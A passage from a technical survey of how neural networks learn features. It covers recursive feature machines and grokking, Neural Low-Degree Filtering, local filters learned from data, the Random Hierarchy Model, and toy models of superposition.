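For very wide networks with one hidden layer, the researchers proved that this correlation approaches 1 at the start of training if the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and the target has a linear part. They also constructed data on which the extra factor of T disrupts the alignment, and their theory accurately predicted the lower correlation. Gradient descent therefore often produces the match, but not always. The calculation covers only the beginning of training, and Simon and colleagues still describe the ansatz as heuristic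 and inexact, though often strikingly accurate.

### A condition at the end of training

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative that must hold when training has converged. At that point, the pull of weight decay, with strength λ, exactly cancels the pull of the prediction error. Multiplying this balance by Wᵀ gives, for squared error,

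λWᵀW = average over the training inputs of [ r(x) · ∇f(x) · xᵀ ]

The theorem's abbreviation is FACT. Its right-hand side uses the same gradients as the AGOP but multiplies each one by the residual and the input instead of by the gradient itself, so an example that the network fits perfectly contributes nothing.

The two formulas can disagree completely. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network with squared activations on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Nearly every input was (1, 1, 0, 0), and about one in 100,000 was a random combination of zeros, ones and twos. At the usual input, the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0). The last two entries are 0 because changing x₃ has no effect while x₄ is 0, and vice versa. The usual input therefore adds 0.0004 to the AGOP entries for x₁ and x₂, while the rare inputs add only about 0.00002 to those for x₃ and x₄.

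The network still has to fit the rare inputs, and the coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times larger, so the network puts most of its weight on x₃ and x₄. After training, WᵀW had a similarity of 0.994 to the theorem's prediction and less than 0.068 to the AGOP. The dataset is contrived, but it shows that a feature can require large weights even if the output is rarely sensitive to it, which the ansatz doesn't account for.

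The ansatz also has an adjustable exponent, which the theorem does not need. In a deep linear network with L layers of weights, a mode of strength s typically ends up with strength s^(1/L) in each layer. For s = 4 and L = 2, the mode has value 4 in W₁ᵀW₁ and 16 in the AGOP, so matching them requires taking the square root of the AGOP. With three layers, it requires the cube root.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the theorem's prediction generally matched the weights of finished networks better than the AGOP did. But its correlation with the weights was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so it explains little about how the features developed. The theorem also requires weight decay.

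Boix-Adsera and colleagues then replaced the AGOP in the RFM with their own matrix. On 120 of the small datasets, average accuracy was 85.2% with the new matrix, 85.1% with the AGOP and 83.7% without feature learning. Since two different update rules work about equally well, the success of RFMs is not evidence that networks use the AGOP in particular.

Both versions also learned sparse parities, including one with 4 relevant bits out of 50, from 50,000 examples. There are 230,300 possible sets of four bits. By the counting argument in the section on sparse parity, a fixed kernel with that many examples can explain at most about 22% of the label's variance, averaged over these sets. An RFM's first predictor uses a fixed kernel, so it typically does poorly on this task. But it must have been more sensitive to the relevant bits than to the others, by enough for later rounds to build on.

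### Grokking without gradient descent

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. The kernel predictor fitted the training pairs exactly in every round, so the training loss was always zero. For the first eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed. Test accuracy then rose sharply to 100%.

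M changed steadily during those rounds. It has 122 rows and columns, one for each possible value of each of the two numbers. The block that links the first number to the second has 61 × 61 = 3,721 entries. By the end of training on addition or subtraction, each entry in this block depended almost entirely on the sum or the difference of the two numbers modulo 61. The block therefore contained only about 61 distinct values, arranged in diagonal stripes. When the entries depend on the difference, the matrix is called circulant. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves, which connects the pattern to the Fourier features of trained networks.

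For multiplication, the same stripes appeared only after the researchers reordered the rows and columns. Every number from 1 to 60 is a power of 2 modulo 61, and multiplying two powers of 2 means adding their exponents, so the researchers put the numbers in order of their exponents. Someone who didn't know this fact could easily have concluded that the RFM had learned no regular features.

To check whether the stripes mattered, Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random matrix of the same striped form and gave them to an ordinary kernel method. The kernel method generalised better than the RFM, without learning any features. The transformation also helped neural networks. When trained on 17.5% of the table, networks given the transformed inputs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred passes, while networks given ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

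The trained networks also had striped features. On the four operations, the correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP ranged from 0.92 to 0.96. In another experiment, networks did not generalise without regularisation, but grokked with either weight decay or a penalty on the size of the AGOP. These results link the two kinds of learner more closely than their similar accuracy curves do.

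Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a general explanation of grokking can't rely on the size of a network's weights or on a late switch from the lazy to the rich regime. An RFM has no such weights, and its features improve from the start. Their conclusion is right for a general explanation, but the accounts in the previous section could still be correct for neural networks, because similar delays can have different causes.

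The RFM's mechanism differs from a neural network's in at least one important way. A network without weight decay stops learning when its residual on the training data is zero. The RFM's features keep improving even though its residual is zero from the first round, because the AGOP depends on the predictor's slope at the training points, not on its errors there.

The theory of why the stripes help is incomplete. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel method with suitable striped matrices carries out the Fourier version of modular arithmetic exactly. But the proof assumes that the training data includes every pair and uses a separate matrix for each possible answer, whereas an RFM uses one matrix and generalises from part of the table.

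### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

An RFM with one matrix can reweight and combine its inputs, but it can't build new features out of the ones it has learned. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a deep version that alternates between applying the AGOP and applying an untrained layer of random nonlinear features. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) introduces Neural LoFi, which has a similar structure but doesn't need to fit a predictor at each layer.

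Let z be the current representation of an input, which at first is the input itself, and let y be the label, shifted so that its average is zero. The algorithm computes

u = average of y · z

C = average of y · zzᵀ

The vector u points in the direction of strongest linear correlation with the label. For any direction v of length 1, vᵀCv is the average of y(v·z)², so C shows which directions have squared activity that correlates with the label. The algorithm projects the representation onto u and the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, then applies random weights and a nonlinearity to produce the next layer's representation. After the last layer, it fits a linear readout.

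For the target x₁x₂ with ten inputs, u is zero. The entry of C for x₁ and x₂ is the average of x₁²x₂², which is 1. Its mirror image is also 1, and all other entries are 0. The eigenvalues are 1 for the direction x₁ + x₂, −1 for x₁ − x₂ and 0 for the other eight directions. The algorithm therefore keeps the same plane as the ideal AGOP, without first fitting a predictor. For Gaussian inputs, C is the matrix of average second derivatives that appears in the one-step analysis of staircase functions.

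Dandi and colleagues derived the procedure from gradient descent that trains one layer at a time, starting from very small weights. Each neuron's step is then approximately a random multiple of u plus a random multiple of Cw, where w is the neuron's weight vector. The Cw term makes the weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grow like e^(cλt), where c is a random number that differs between neurons. When ct = 5, weights along a direction with λ = 1 have grown 148-fold, compared with 2.7-fold for λ = 0.2. In neurons where c is negative, weights grow along directions with large negative eigenvalues instead. Each neuron ends up with a random mixture of the leading directions, and the algorithm's random expansion imitates this mixture.

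The approximation leaves out higher-order correlations. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ with independent ±1 inputs, both u and C are zero, so the procedure finds nothing when applied directly to the inputs. Dandi and colleagues point out that higher-order versions would require tensors instead of matrices, which would make the computation much harder.

Neural LoFi can work well when a complicated target is built from simple steps. In one example, quadratic functions of d inputs give √d hidden variables, a quadratic function of these gives a single number, and the label is the tanh of that number. If d = 100 and we ignore constants, a fixed kernel needs at least d⁴ = 100 million examples to beat guessing, while Neural LoFi needs about d^2.5 = 100,000. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, Neural LoFi's error dropped at about the predicted number of examples. Dandi and colleagues argue that a deep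 RFM would also need about d⁴ examples, because it has to fit a useful predictor before it can improve its features. They proved that RFMs face this kind of obstacle on a simpler target.

### Tests against trained networks

Dandi and colleagues tested Neural LoFi on CIFAR-10, with the classes grouped into animals and vehicles. Its test error was consistently lower than that of a linear model or random features. It matched or beat networks trained by backpropagation when data was limited, and early in training when there was more data. With enough data and training time, the networks did better. They present the algorithm as a model of feature learning, not as a replacement for backpropagation.

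Similar test errors don't show that two learners use the same features, so the researchers also compared the features directly. They took the eight strongest directions of hidden activity in each layer of a trained four-layer network and measured their overlap with the directions that Neural LoFi had selected. When they trained the network one layer at a time, each layer's overlap rose while that layer was training and then stayed roughly constant. When they trained all the layers together, as is normal, this sequence disappeared. The agreement was therefore clearest with layer-by-layer training, which the theory assumes.

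The theory also predicts how much data each feature needs. A feature becomes detectable when its correlation with the label exceeds the noise, which is roughly proportional to √(D/n), where n is the number of examples and D is the effective number of directions still under consideration. If the correlation is 0.1, D is 100 and the constant of proportionality is 1, detecting the feature takes about 10,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, individual features did appear near the predicted sample sizes. This test compared Neural LoFi's features with those it found on 60,000 images, so it confirms the theory for the algorithm but doesn't show that trained networks learn each feature at the same sample size.

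### What matching matrices leave out

Even if an RFM's matrix matches WᵀW exactly, it doesn't determine what the individual neurons do because, as in a deep linear network, different sets of neurons can give the same similarities between inputs. For example, two neurons with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same WᵀW as two with weights (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). In modular addition, neurons that each use a single frequency can give the same striped matrix as neurons that mix all the frequencies. RFMs therefore can't explain why each trained neuron specialises in one frequency. That specialisation depends on the nonlinearity that each neuron applies.

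Architecture still matters with these algorithms, because each has built-in biases. Mallinar and colleagues used several kernels, including (xᵀMx′)², whose features are products of pairs of inputs. A network with squared activations computes the same products, and modular addition requires them. A Gaussian kernel also worked, so the quadratic kernel wasn't essential, but both supply nonlinear features that the algorithm didn't have to learn. Similarly, xRFM's option to ignore off-diagonal entries biases it toward individual variables.

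A network's architecture can determine which features Neural LoFi favours. For a convolutional network, Dandi and colleagues computed C from small patches of each image and averaged it over all positions. The leading directions included a colour-sensitive filter, followed by filters that respond to local contrast and edges. The algorithm trained no hidden layers, but it relied on the convolutional assumption that the same small patterns can be useful anywhere in an image.

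## Local filters and hierarchical grammars: what data and architecture contribute

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image because each hidden neuron receives input from only a small patch and neurons at different positions share the same weights. A fully connected network has neither restriction, but it can represent the same filters by keeping most of its weights at zero. Training can produce these filters in a fully connected network, though only on some kinds of data.

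### Local filters without local wiring

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons to sort artificial 28 × 28 pixel images into two classes. The classes differ only in the distance over which brightness varies, about 3 pixels in one and about 6 in the other. Every pixel averages zero in both classes, so the network has to detect how pixels vary together. The statistics are the same at every position.

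To make an image, the researchers drew a smooth random pattern from a Gaussian distribution, multiplied it by a number called the gain, and passed each pixel through an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. When the gain is small, the function is almost linear and the image stays blurry. A large gain pushes most pixels close to one of two values, which creates sharp edges between light and dark regions.

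The network reached over 98% accuracy on images with sharp edges. About half of its neurons, those that detect the class with slower variation, had large weights only in one small region. The other half had wave-like weights across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured this localization with the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the weights' fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1/16 for a neuron with equal weights on 16 pixels and zero elsewhere, and 1/784 for one with equal weights on all 784 pixels.

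They then trained the same network on a control dataset. For each class, they drew new images from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the original images, so any two pixels were correlated exactly as before. Accuracy fell only slightly, but no neuron developed a local filter, and all the weights were wave-like. The local filters must therefore depend on more than the correlations between pairs of pixels.

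With enough hidden neurons, the centres of the local filters covered the whole input. The filters were also shaped much like those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The fully connected network had therefore learned locality and approximate weight sharing from the data alone.

### Why sharp edges matter

In these images, the covariance between two pixels depends only on the distance between them. The covariance matrix is therefore circulant, like the striped matrices in modular addition, and its eigenvectors are waves. With Gaussian data, the covariance determines the gradient completely, so the weights converge to a combination of a few waves.

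With non-Gaussian data, the gradient has further terms. Ingrosso and Goldt worked out the most important one for a single neuron. It depends on averages of products of four pixels, after subtracting what the covariance predicts, and it is zero for Gaussian data. When they deleted this term from their equation, the weights stayed spread out at every gain. The term matters only later in training. Networks trained on sharp images and on the Gaussian control had the same error at first, and their errors began to differ at about the time the filters became local.

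Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, found a simpler description for a single ReLU neuron. Let ρ be the correlation between a pixel and the neuron's weighted sum in the class with slower variation. Early in training, the weight on that pixel changes at a rate proportional to φ(ρ) minus a term that depends only on covariances. The shape of φ depends on how the values of a single pixel are distributed. Their formula gives these values:

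| Correlation ρ | φ for Gaussian pixels | φ for pixels that are always +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

For Gaussian pixels, φ is proportional to ρ, so no region gains an extra advantage, but for two-valued pixels φ rises faster than ρ, and the weights grow disproportionately where the neuron already responds most strongly. Neighbouring pixels are correlated and share this advantage, so the weights concentrate in one patch. The starting weights determine the patch's location. In 26 of 28 runs, the equation predicted the exact pixel at which the trained filter peaked.

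Whether φ rises faster or slower than ρ depends mainly on the excess kurtosis of a single pixel. Because the pixel's average is zero, this is the average fourth power of its value divided by the square of its variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian pixel, −2 for a two-valued pixel and positive for a pixel that is usually close to zero but occasionally extreme. Lufkin and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently negative excess kurtosis produces local filters and a sufficiently positive one prevents them. They varied the excess kurtosis in two families of artificial data, using 30 sets of starting weights for each setting. The inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to 0 when it was positive, with little variation between runs.

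Non-Gaussian data alone are not enough to produce local filters, although the earlier result might suggest they are. Lufkin and colleagues proved that a class of distributions with elliptical contours leads to wave-like weights, even though some of these distributions are extremely non-Gaussian. Independent component analysis, an older method for finding local filters, searches for directions in which the data look as non-Gaussian as possible. It found local filters in data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, where the neural network theory predicts none.

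The single-neuron condition also predicted the behaviour of networks with ten hidden neurons, although some filters stayed wave-like when the output weights could change too. An important limitation of the theory is that its filters have no preferred angle, whereas early neurons in real image networks often respond to edges at a particular angle.

### The same rule with different inputs

Input statistics can also determine whether a network learns anything. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) treats an image as a collection of patterns, such as lines and rectangles, from a dictionary of D patterns. The label depends only on how many of k particular patterns are present. If it depends on whether that number is odd or even, the task is sparse parity with patterns instead of bits.

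Suppose the label depends on whether an image contains an odd or even number of five relevant patterns. If each pattern appears independently in half of the images, no single pattern helps to predict the label. Now suppose the patterns are independent in only half of the images, and in the other half they are either all present or all absent. The labelling rule is the same, but an image with any given pattern now contains an odd number of them 75% of the time. This correlation gives gradient descent a direction to follow, much as the first term of a staircase target does.

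Shi and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn such tasks if each relevant pattern correlates with the label and the background patterns are independent of everything else. The first gradient step moves the hidden neurons' weights toward the sum of the relevant patterns but leaves many small errors on background patterns. The second step shrinks these errors relative to the useful weights. In a simulation with 100 patterns, five of them relevant, a classifier trained on the hidden features scored 52% after the first step and about 100% after the second. In a model with fixed features, either the number of features or the output weights would have to be exponential in k.

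They also proved that the task becomes infeasible for statistical-query algorithms if each pattern appears independently half of the time. If there are N possible sets of k patterns, such an algorithm needs at least ∛N/2 queries, or a precision (1/τ) of at least ∛N/2, to do noticeably better than guessing. For 100 patterns, five of them relevant, this bound is just 211, so the theorem rules out learning in practice only for larger k. In the simulation, though, the network and two fixed-feature methods all scored close to chance on this smaller task without the input structure.

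The comparison is less clean with real images. Shi and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and Gaussian noise, both labeled by a previously trained network. The new network learned the photographs about as well as usual but learned the noise images more slowly and less accurately. This fits their account, but the labels on noise may follow a more complicated rule than the labels on photographs, which could also explain the difference.

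### The Random Hierarchy Model

The patterns in that dictionary have no parts, whereas faces contain eyes and sentences contain phrases. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the Random Hierarchy Model to study data with several levels of parts. It is a simple grammar that generates each input from its class label, with these settings:

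- n_c is the number of classes.
- L is the number of levels of rules.
- s is the branching factor, the number of lower-level symbols that replace one higher-level symbol.
- m is the number of synonyms, the different groups of s symbols that can replace the same symbol.
- v is the number of symbols available at each level.

The rules are random but fixed within a task, and no group of symbols can come from two different parents. To generate an input, the model replaces the class label with one of its m groups, then replaces each symbol in that group, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the bottom row of s^L symbols and has to predict the class.

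With n_c = m = v = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, a class becomes 2 symbols, then 4, then 8. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices with eight options each, so each class has 8⁷ possible inputs and the eight classes together have 8⁸ = 16,777,216. At each level, the 64 possible pairs of symbols form eight groups of eight synonyms.

Replacing a pair with a synonym never changes the class. If a network represents all eight synonyms in the same way, it reduces the eight input symbols to four. Repeating this at the next level leaves two symbols, and repeating it again gives the class. To test whether trained networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced pairs with synonyms and measured how much the hidden activity changed, compared with the difference between two unrelated inputs. The activity changed a lot when the network had too few training examples, but hardly changed once it had enough to generalise.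 Layers from the second on were insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms, and each deeper layer was also insensitive to swaps one level higher.

### How many examples reveal the synonyms

The training data doesn't label synonyms, but the network can identify them from how often each pair occurs with each class. Consider the first pair of symbols in the example above. Starting from a given class, three successive choices determine this pair, so there are 8³ = 512 equally likely paths to 64 possible pairs, or 8 paths per pair on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number typically differs from 8 by about √8, or 35%. A pair might have 11 paths from one class and 5 from another, so it is evidence for the first class. For any given class, synonyms always have the same number of paths as each other, because their shared parent is equally likely to produce any of them.

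A training set gives only an estimate of these frequencies. With P examples, a given class and a given first pair occur together about P/(8 × 64) times. For P = 4,096 this is again 8, with a random error of about 35%. At this point, the sampling noise is as large as the real differences between groups of synonyms. With fewer examples the noise hides the differences, and with more they become visible. In general, the two are equal when

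m^L / (mv) = P / (n_c mv)

which gives P = n_c m^L. The vocabulary size v cancels out.

In the example, the network needs about 4,096 of the 16,777,216 possible inputs, or one in 4,096. This fraction shrinks quickly with depth. A fourth level would double the input length to 16 symbols and raise the number of possible inputs to about 280 trillion, but the network would need only about 32,768 of them.

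Gradient descent uses the same counts. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer that receives only one group of symbols and is trained for one step. The change in a neuron's response to a pair is a weighted sum, over the classes, of how much more often the pair occurs with that class than with the average class. Synonyms have the same true frequencies in each class, so with enough data the neuron's response to each synonym changes by the same amount. When the researchers trained deep convolutional networks in the ordinary way on complete inputs, the number of examples needed closely followed n_c m^L across different numbers of classes, synonyms and levels.

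### Depth, wiring and correlations

The formula holds only for some networks. The table gives the results of Cagnetta and colleagues for different kinds of network and, where their formulas allow it, what these imply for the example:

| Network | Examples needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, fully connected | A substantial fraction of all possible inputs | Millions |
| Deep convolutional, lazy training | Fails even with nearly all possible inputs | – |
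| Deep, fully connected | About s^L × n_c m^L | About 32,768 |
| Deep convolutional, rich training | About n_c m^L | About 4,096 |

A network with one hidden layer could in principle represent the rule, but it has no intermediate layer in which to replace pairs with their parents. The lazy convolutional network had the right depth and filter size, and it picked up some correlations between individual patches and the class. But its features were fixed, so it couldn't build the next level from those correlations. Hierarchical data therefore require both depth and feature learning.

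In a further experiment, the researchers chose the rules so that every group of symbols, at every level, was equally common in all classes. The data were still hierarchical, and the convolutional network's filters still matched the hierarchy. Yet for vocabularies of more than two symbols, the network's error stayed close to chance even when it trained on over 90% of all possible inputs. With n_c = m = v = 2, this version of the task is to compute the parity of all the input bits. A hierarchy is therefore not enough for the network to learn the task unless its lower levels also correlate with the label.

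Ordinary training doesn't use these correlations as efficiently as possible. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that alternating single gradient steps with explicit clustering of similar groups needs only about √n_c × m^L training points, or about 1,450 in the example. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) proves that a clustering algorithm can also recover the hidden levels without class labels. The algorithm clusters groups of symbols by their contexts, treats each cluster as a new symbol and repeats the procedure.

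These results for neural networks first came from experiments and an approximate argument. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, that a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time can learn the task from a number of examples that grows approximately like m^L. The proof assumes that the designer knows the branching factor and has matched the filters to it. As in Neural Low-Degree Filtering, each layer applies a fixed nonlinear expansion as well as weights learned from the labels. The layers learn substitutes that are good enough for the next layer to build on, rather than the exact rules, which are impossible to recover in general without seeing the hidden symbols. The claim that a shallow network needs about m^(s^L) examples is still a conjecture.

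The formula can roughly estimate how many examples a network needs to learn from real images. With 10 classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it predicts about 1,000 to 30,000, which Cagnetta and colleagues found comparable to what a modern image network needs on CIFAR-10. But the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses, and the range is so wide that the agreement only weakly supports the model.

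### Transformers and convolutional networks on the same grammar

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text rather than class labels. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of this task in which the network predicts the last symbol of a sequence from the Random Hierarchy Model, given all the symbols before it.

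The useful signal is now the correlation between the last symbol and earlier groups of symbols. This correlation weakens with distance in the tree, so learning to use distant context takes more data. How much more depends on whether the network can reuse what it has learned about nearby groups. A convolutional network can, because it applies the same filters at every position and the grammar's rules are also the same everywhere. Once it has learned the synonyms from the group closest to the last symbol, where the correlation is strongest, it can recognise them at any position. It can then correlate the last symbol with distant hidden symbols, which carry a stronger signal than the raw symbols below them. A transformer's architecture doesn't make it treat distant groups the same way, so it needs enough data to detect their own weak correlations with the last symbol.

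With 16 symbols, m = 4 and s = 2, leaving out a constant factor, the theory predicts these thresholds:

| Context the network can use | Examples for a transformer | Examples for a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 symbols | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Last 8 symbols | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Last 16 symbols | 262,144 | 16,384 |

Four-layer networks learned in the predicted stages, and the convolutional networks' loss fell faster than the transformers', at about the predicted rate. The researchers had trained the two architectures with different optimisers, so they also trained a transformer with the convolutional networks' optimiser. This delayed its progress by a constant factor but did not change how its loss depended on the amount of data.

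Convolutional networks differ from transformers in both locality and weight sharing. To separate the two, the researchers trained a network with local connections but separate weights at each position. Its first two drops in loss came at about the same time as the convolutional network's. After that it fell behind, and the rest of its loss curve had the same shape as the transformer's. The convolutional network's faster learning at the later stages therefore comes mainly from weight sharing.

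Weight sharing offers no such advantage in the one-step analysis of the classification task. There, every group of input symbols is equally far from the class label in the tree, so no position gives a stronger signal that the network could transfer to the others.

Despite the difference in speed, both architectures ended up with similar representations. Cagnetta and colleagues either replaced a hidden symbol or kept it and changed only how the grammar expanded it. In both architectures, the last layer became sensitive to replacing the symbol and insensitive to changing its expansion, first for nearby symbols and later for more distant ones.

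The comparison favours convolutional networks in that their filters were exactly the size of the grammar's groups. The transformers also had only attention layers, which made them simpler than those in language models. In real sentences, phrases vary in length and position, which attention may handle better than fixed filters.

### Differences in kind and differences in cost

Some architectural differences determine whether a network can learn a task from a realistic amount of data. On the Random Hierarchy Model, for example, the number of examples needed appears to grow exponentially with the length of the input unless the network has several layers whose features can change.

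Among deep networks that learn features, the architecture changes only how much data they need. In the classification task, a fully connected network needs about s^L times as many examples as a convolutional one, where s^L is the number of input symbols. In the prediction task, the ratio between the two architectures' data requirements grows with the context length. With the settings in the last table, doubling the usable context takes 16 times as much data for a transformer and 4 times as much for a convolutional network. Both requirements still grow as a power of the context length, and both networks build the same hierarchy.

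It is harder to tell whether local filters come from the data or the architecture. A fully connected network can learn them from the artificial images, but Ingrosso and Goldt used as many as 100,000 training examples per pixel in one experiment, or 40 million images of 20 × 20 pixels. On ordinary photographs, fully connected networks don't develop convolutional structure without extra techniques such as removing weights during training. They might need far more data, or gradient descent might not lead from random fully connected weights to a convolutional solution. Ingrosso and Goldt cite earlier experiments that support the second explanation.

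### From grammars to natural language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, applied the comparison of signal and noise to real text. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers measured the correlation between two tokens a distance n apart and found that it falls roughly like n^(−β). In a training set of P tokens, the sampling noise is about 1/√P, so a model can use context up to a distance that grows like P^(1/(2β)).

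Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum roughly like n^(−γ). Combining the two relations gives the part of the loss that more data can still remove:

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The researchers tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Fall in excess loss with ten times the data |
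|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 28% |

The researchers trained transformers similar to the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA on different amounts of each text. The loss fell at about the predicted rates. When they rescaled data size and loss using the measured values of β and γ, the learning curves for different context lengths also nearly coincided. This is a stricter test than matching one slope because it checks whether longer contexts become useful at the predicted amounts of data.

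The prediction relies on trained models as well as word counts. Most long contexts occur only once, so counts can't give γ, and the researchers instead estimated it from how the models' loss falls with context length. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context whose correlations it can detect. The experiments supported this assumption for transformers, but the researchers expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

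In these experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current language models train on trillions of tokens and can process over 100,000 at once. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures, perhaps including convolutional networks, have the same exponent on natural language and differ only in constant factors. Weight sharing improved the exponent on the toy grammar, which is a reason to doubt this. But the grammar's groups always have the same size and start at regular positions, and a fixed filter can exploit this regularity, which English sentences lack. Training convolutional networks on the same two collections of text would show whether weight sharing also improves the exponent on natural language.

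## More features than neurons: superposition and the unit of representation

In the toy models so far, the hidden layer usually had room for every useful feature, but a language model has to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens, and probably many more concepts, with hidden vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. It can do this by giving features overlapping directions, which is called superposition, but activity from one feature then interferes with the others.

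### A network with more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off with a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input x is a list of n features, and the hidden layer h has only m values, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The network reads the feature back along the same direction, so its output for feature i is

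x′ᵢ = ReLU( |Wᵢ|²xᵢ + sum over the other features j of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ )

The sum is the interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a space of m dimensions can have at most m such directions.

Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with the error on feature i weighted by its importance, Iᵢ. The features are the inputs, so we know what the network should represent.

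With 20 features, five hidden values and importances that fell as 0.7ⁱ, the network stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the rest when all the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A network without the ReLU stored only the top five at every level of sparsity.

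The ReLU removes negative interference. If only one feature is active and it pushes another feature's output below zero, the ReLU sets that output to zero, the correct value for an inactive feature. A negative bias can also cancel small positive interference. Errors remain mainly when several features are active at once, which is rare if the features are sparse.

### Two features in one dimension

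The smallest case has one hidden value and two equally important features, each active with probability p = 1 − S. The network can store one feature and always output the mean of the other. A feature's mean is p/2 and its average square is p/3, so the loss is the variance of the ignored feature:

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

It can also store both features in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss is

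p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

Sharing the dimension is therefore better when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which means p < 4/7.

| Probability of being active | Loss with one feature stored | Loss with both stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

At p = 4/7 the two losses are equal, but the weights are (1, 0) for one and (1, −1) for the other. The best weights therefore jump as p passes this value, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. The value of p at which this happens depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the same calculation shows that sharing beats ignoring it only when p is below 0.16.

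They also trained ten networks of this size for each setting, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01. The results also showed sharp boundaries, in roughly the pattern such a calculation predicts.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more dimensions, features can share them in more ways. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden values, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied:

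Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / (sum over all features j of (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²)

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. For two features in opposite directions, the sum in the denominator is 1 + 1, so D = ½. The values that appeared in training clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
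| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Arranging features in pairs that point in opposite directions worked best over a wide range of sparsity. In a large hidden layer, features tend to form several small shapes at right angles to one another, so each feature interferes with only a few others.

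When five features are arranged as a pentagon, the tighter packing causes interference that the ReLU only partly removes. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so with directions of length 1, a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's output. It adds −0.81 to each of the other two outputs, and the ReLU removes this negative interference. A slight negative bias reduces the positive interference, and the directions grow a little longer to compensate.

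These shapes also depend on how the features differ. In a pentagon of features that were each active 5% of the time, making one feature more common pushed the others away from it. When that feature was made rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room and neighbouring ones if there isn't. If there is even less room, the network stores only their sum. Features that rarely occur together tend to get opposite directions, because they seldom interfere.

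During training, features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another, and the loss dropped at the same moments, another small example of a loss curve made up of separate drops. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks, but are much less sure that the regular shapes and the jumps do.

### Storage and scaling laws

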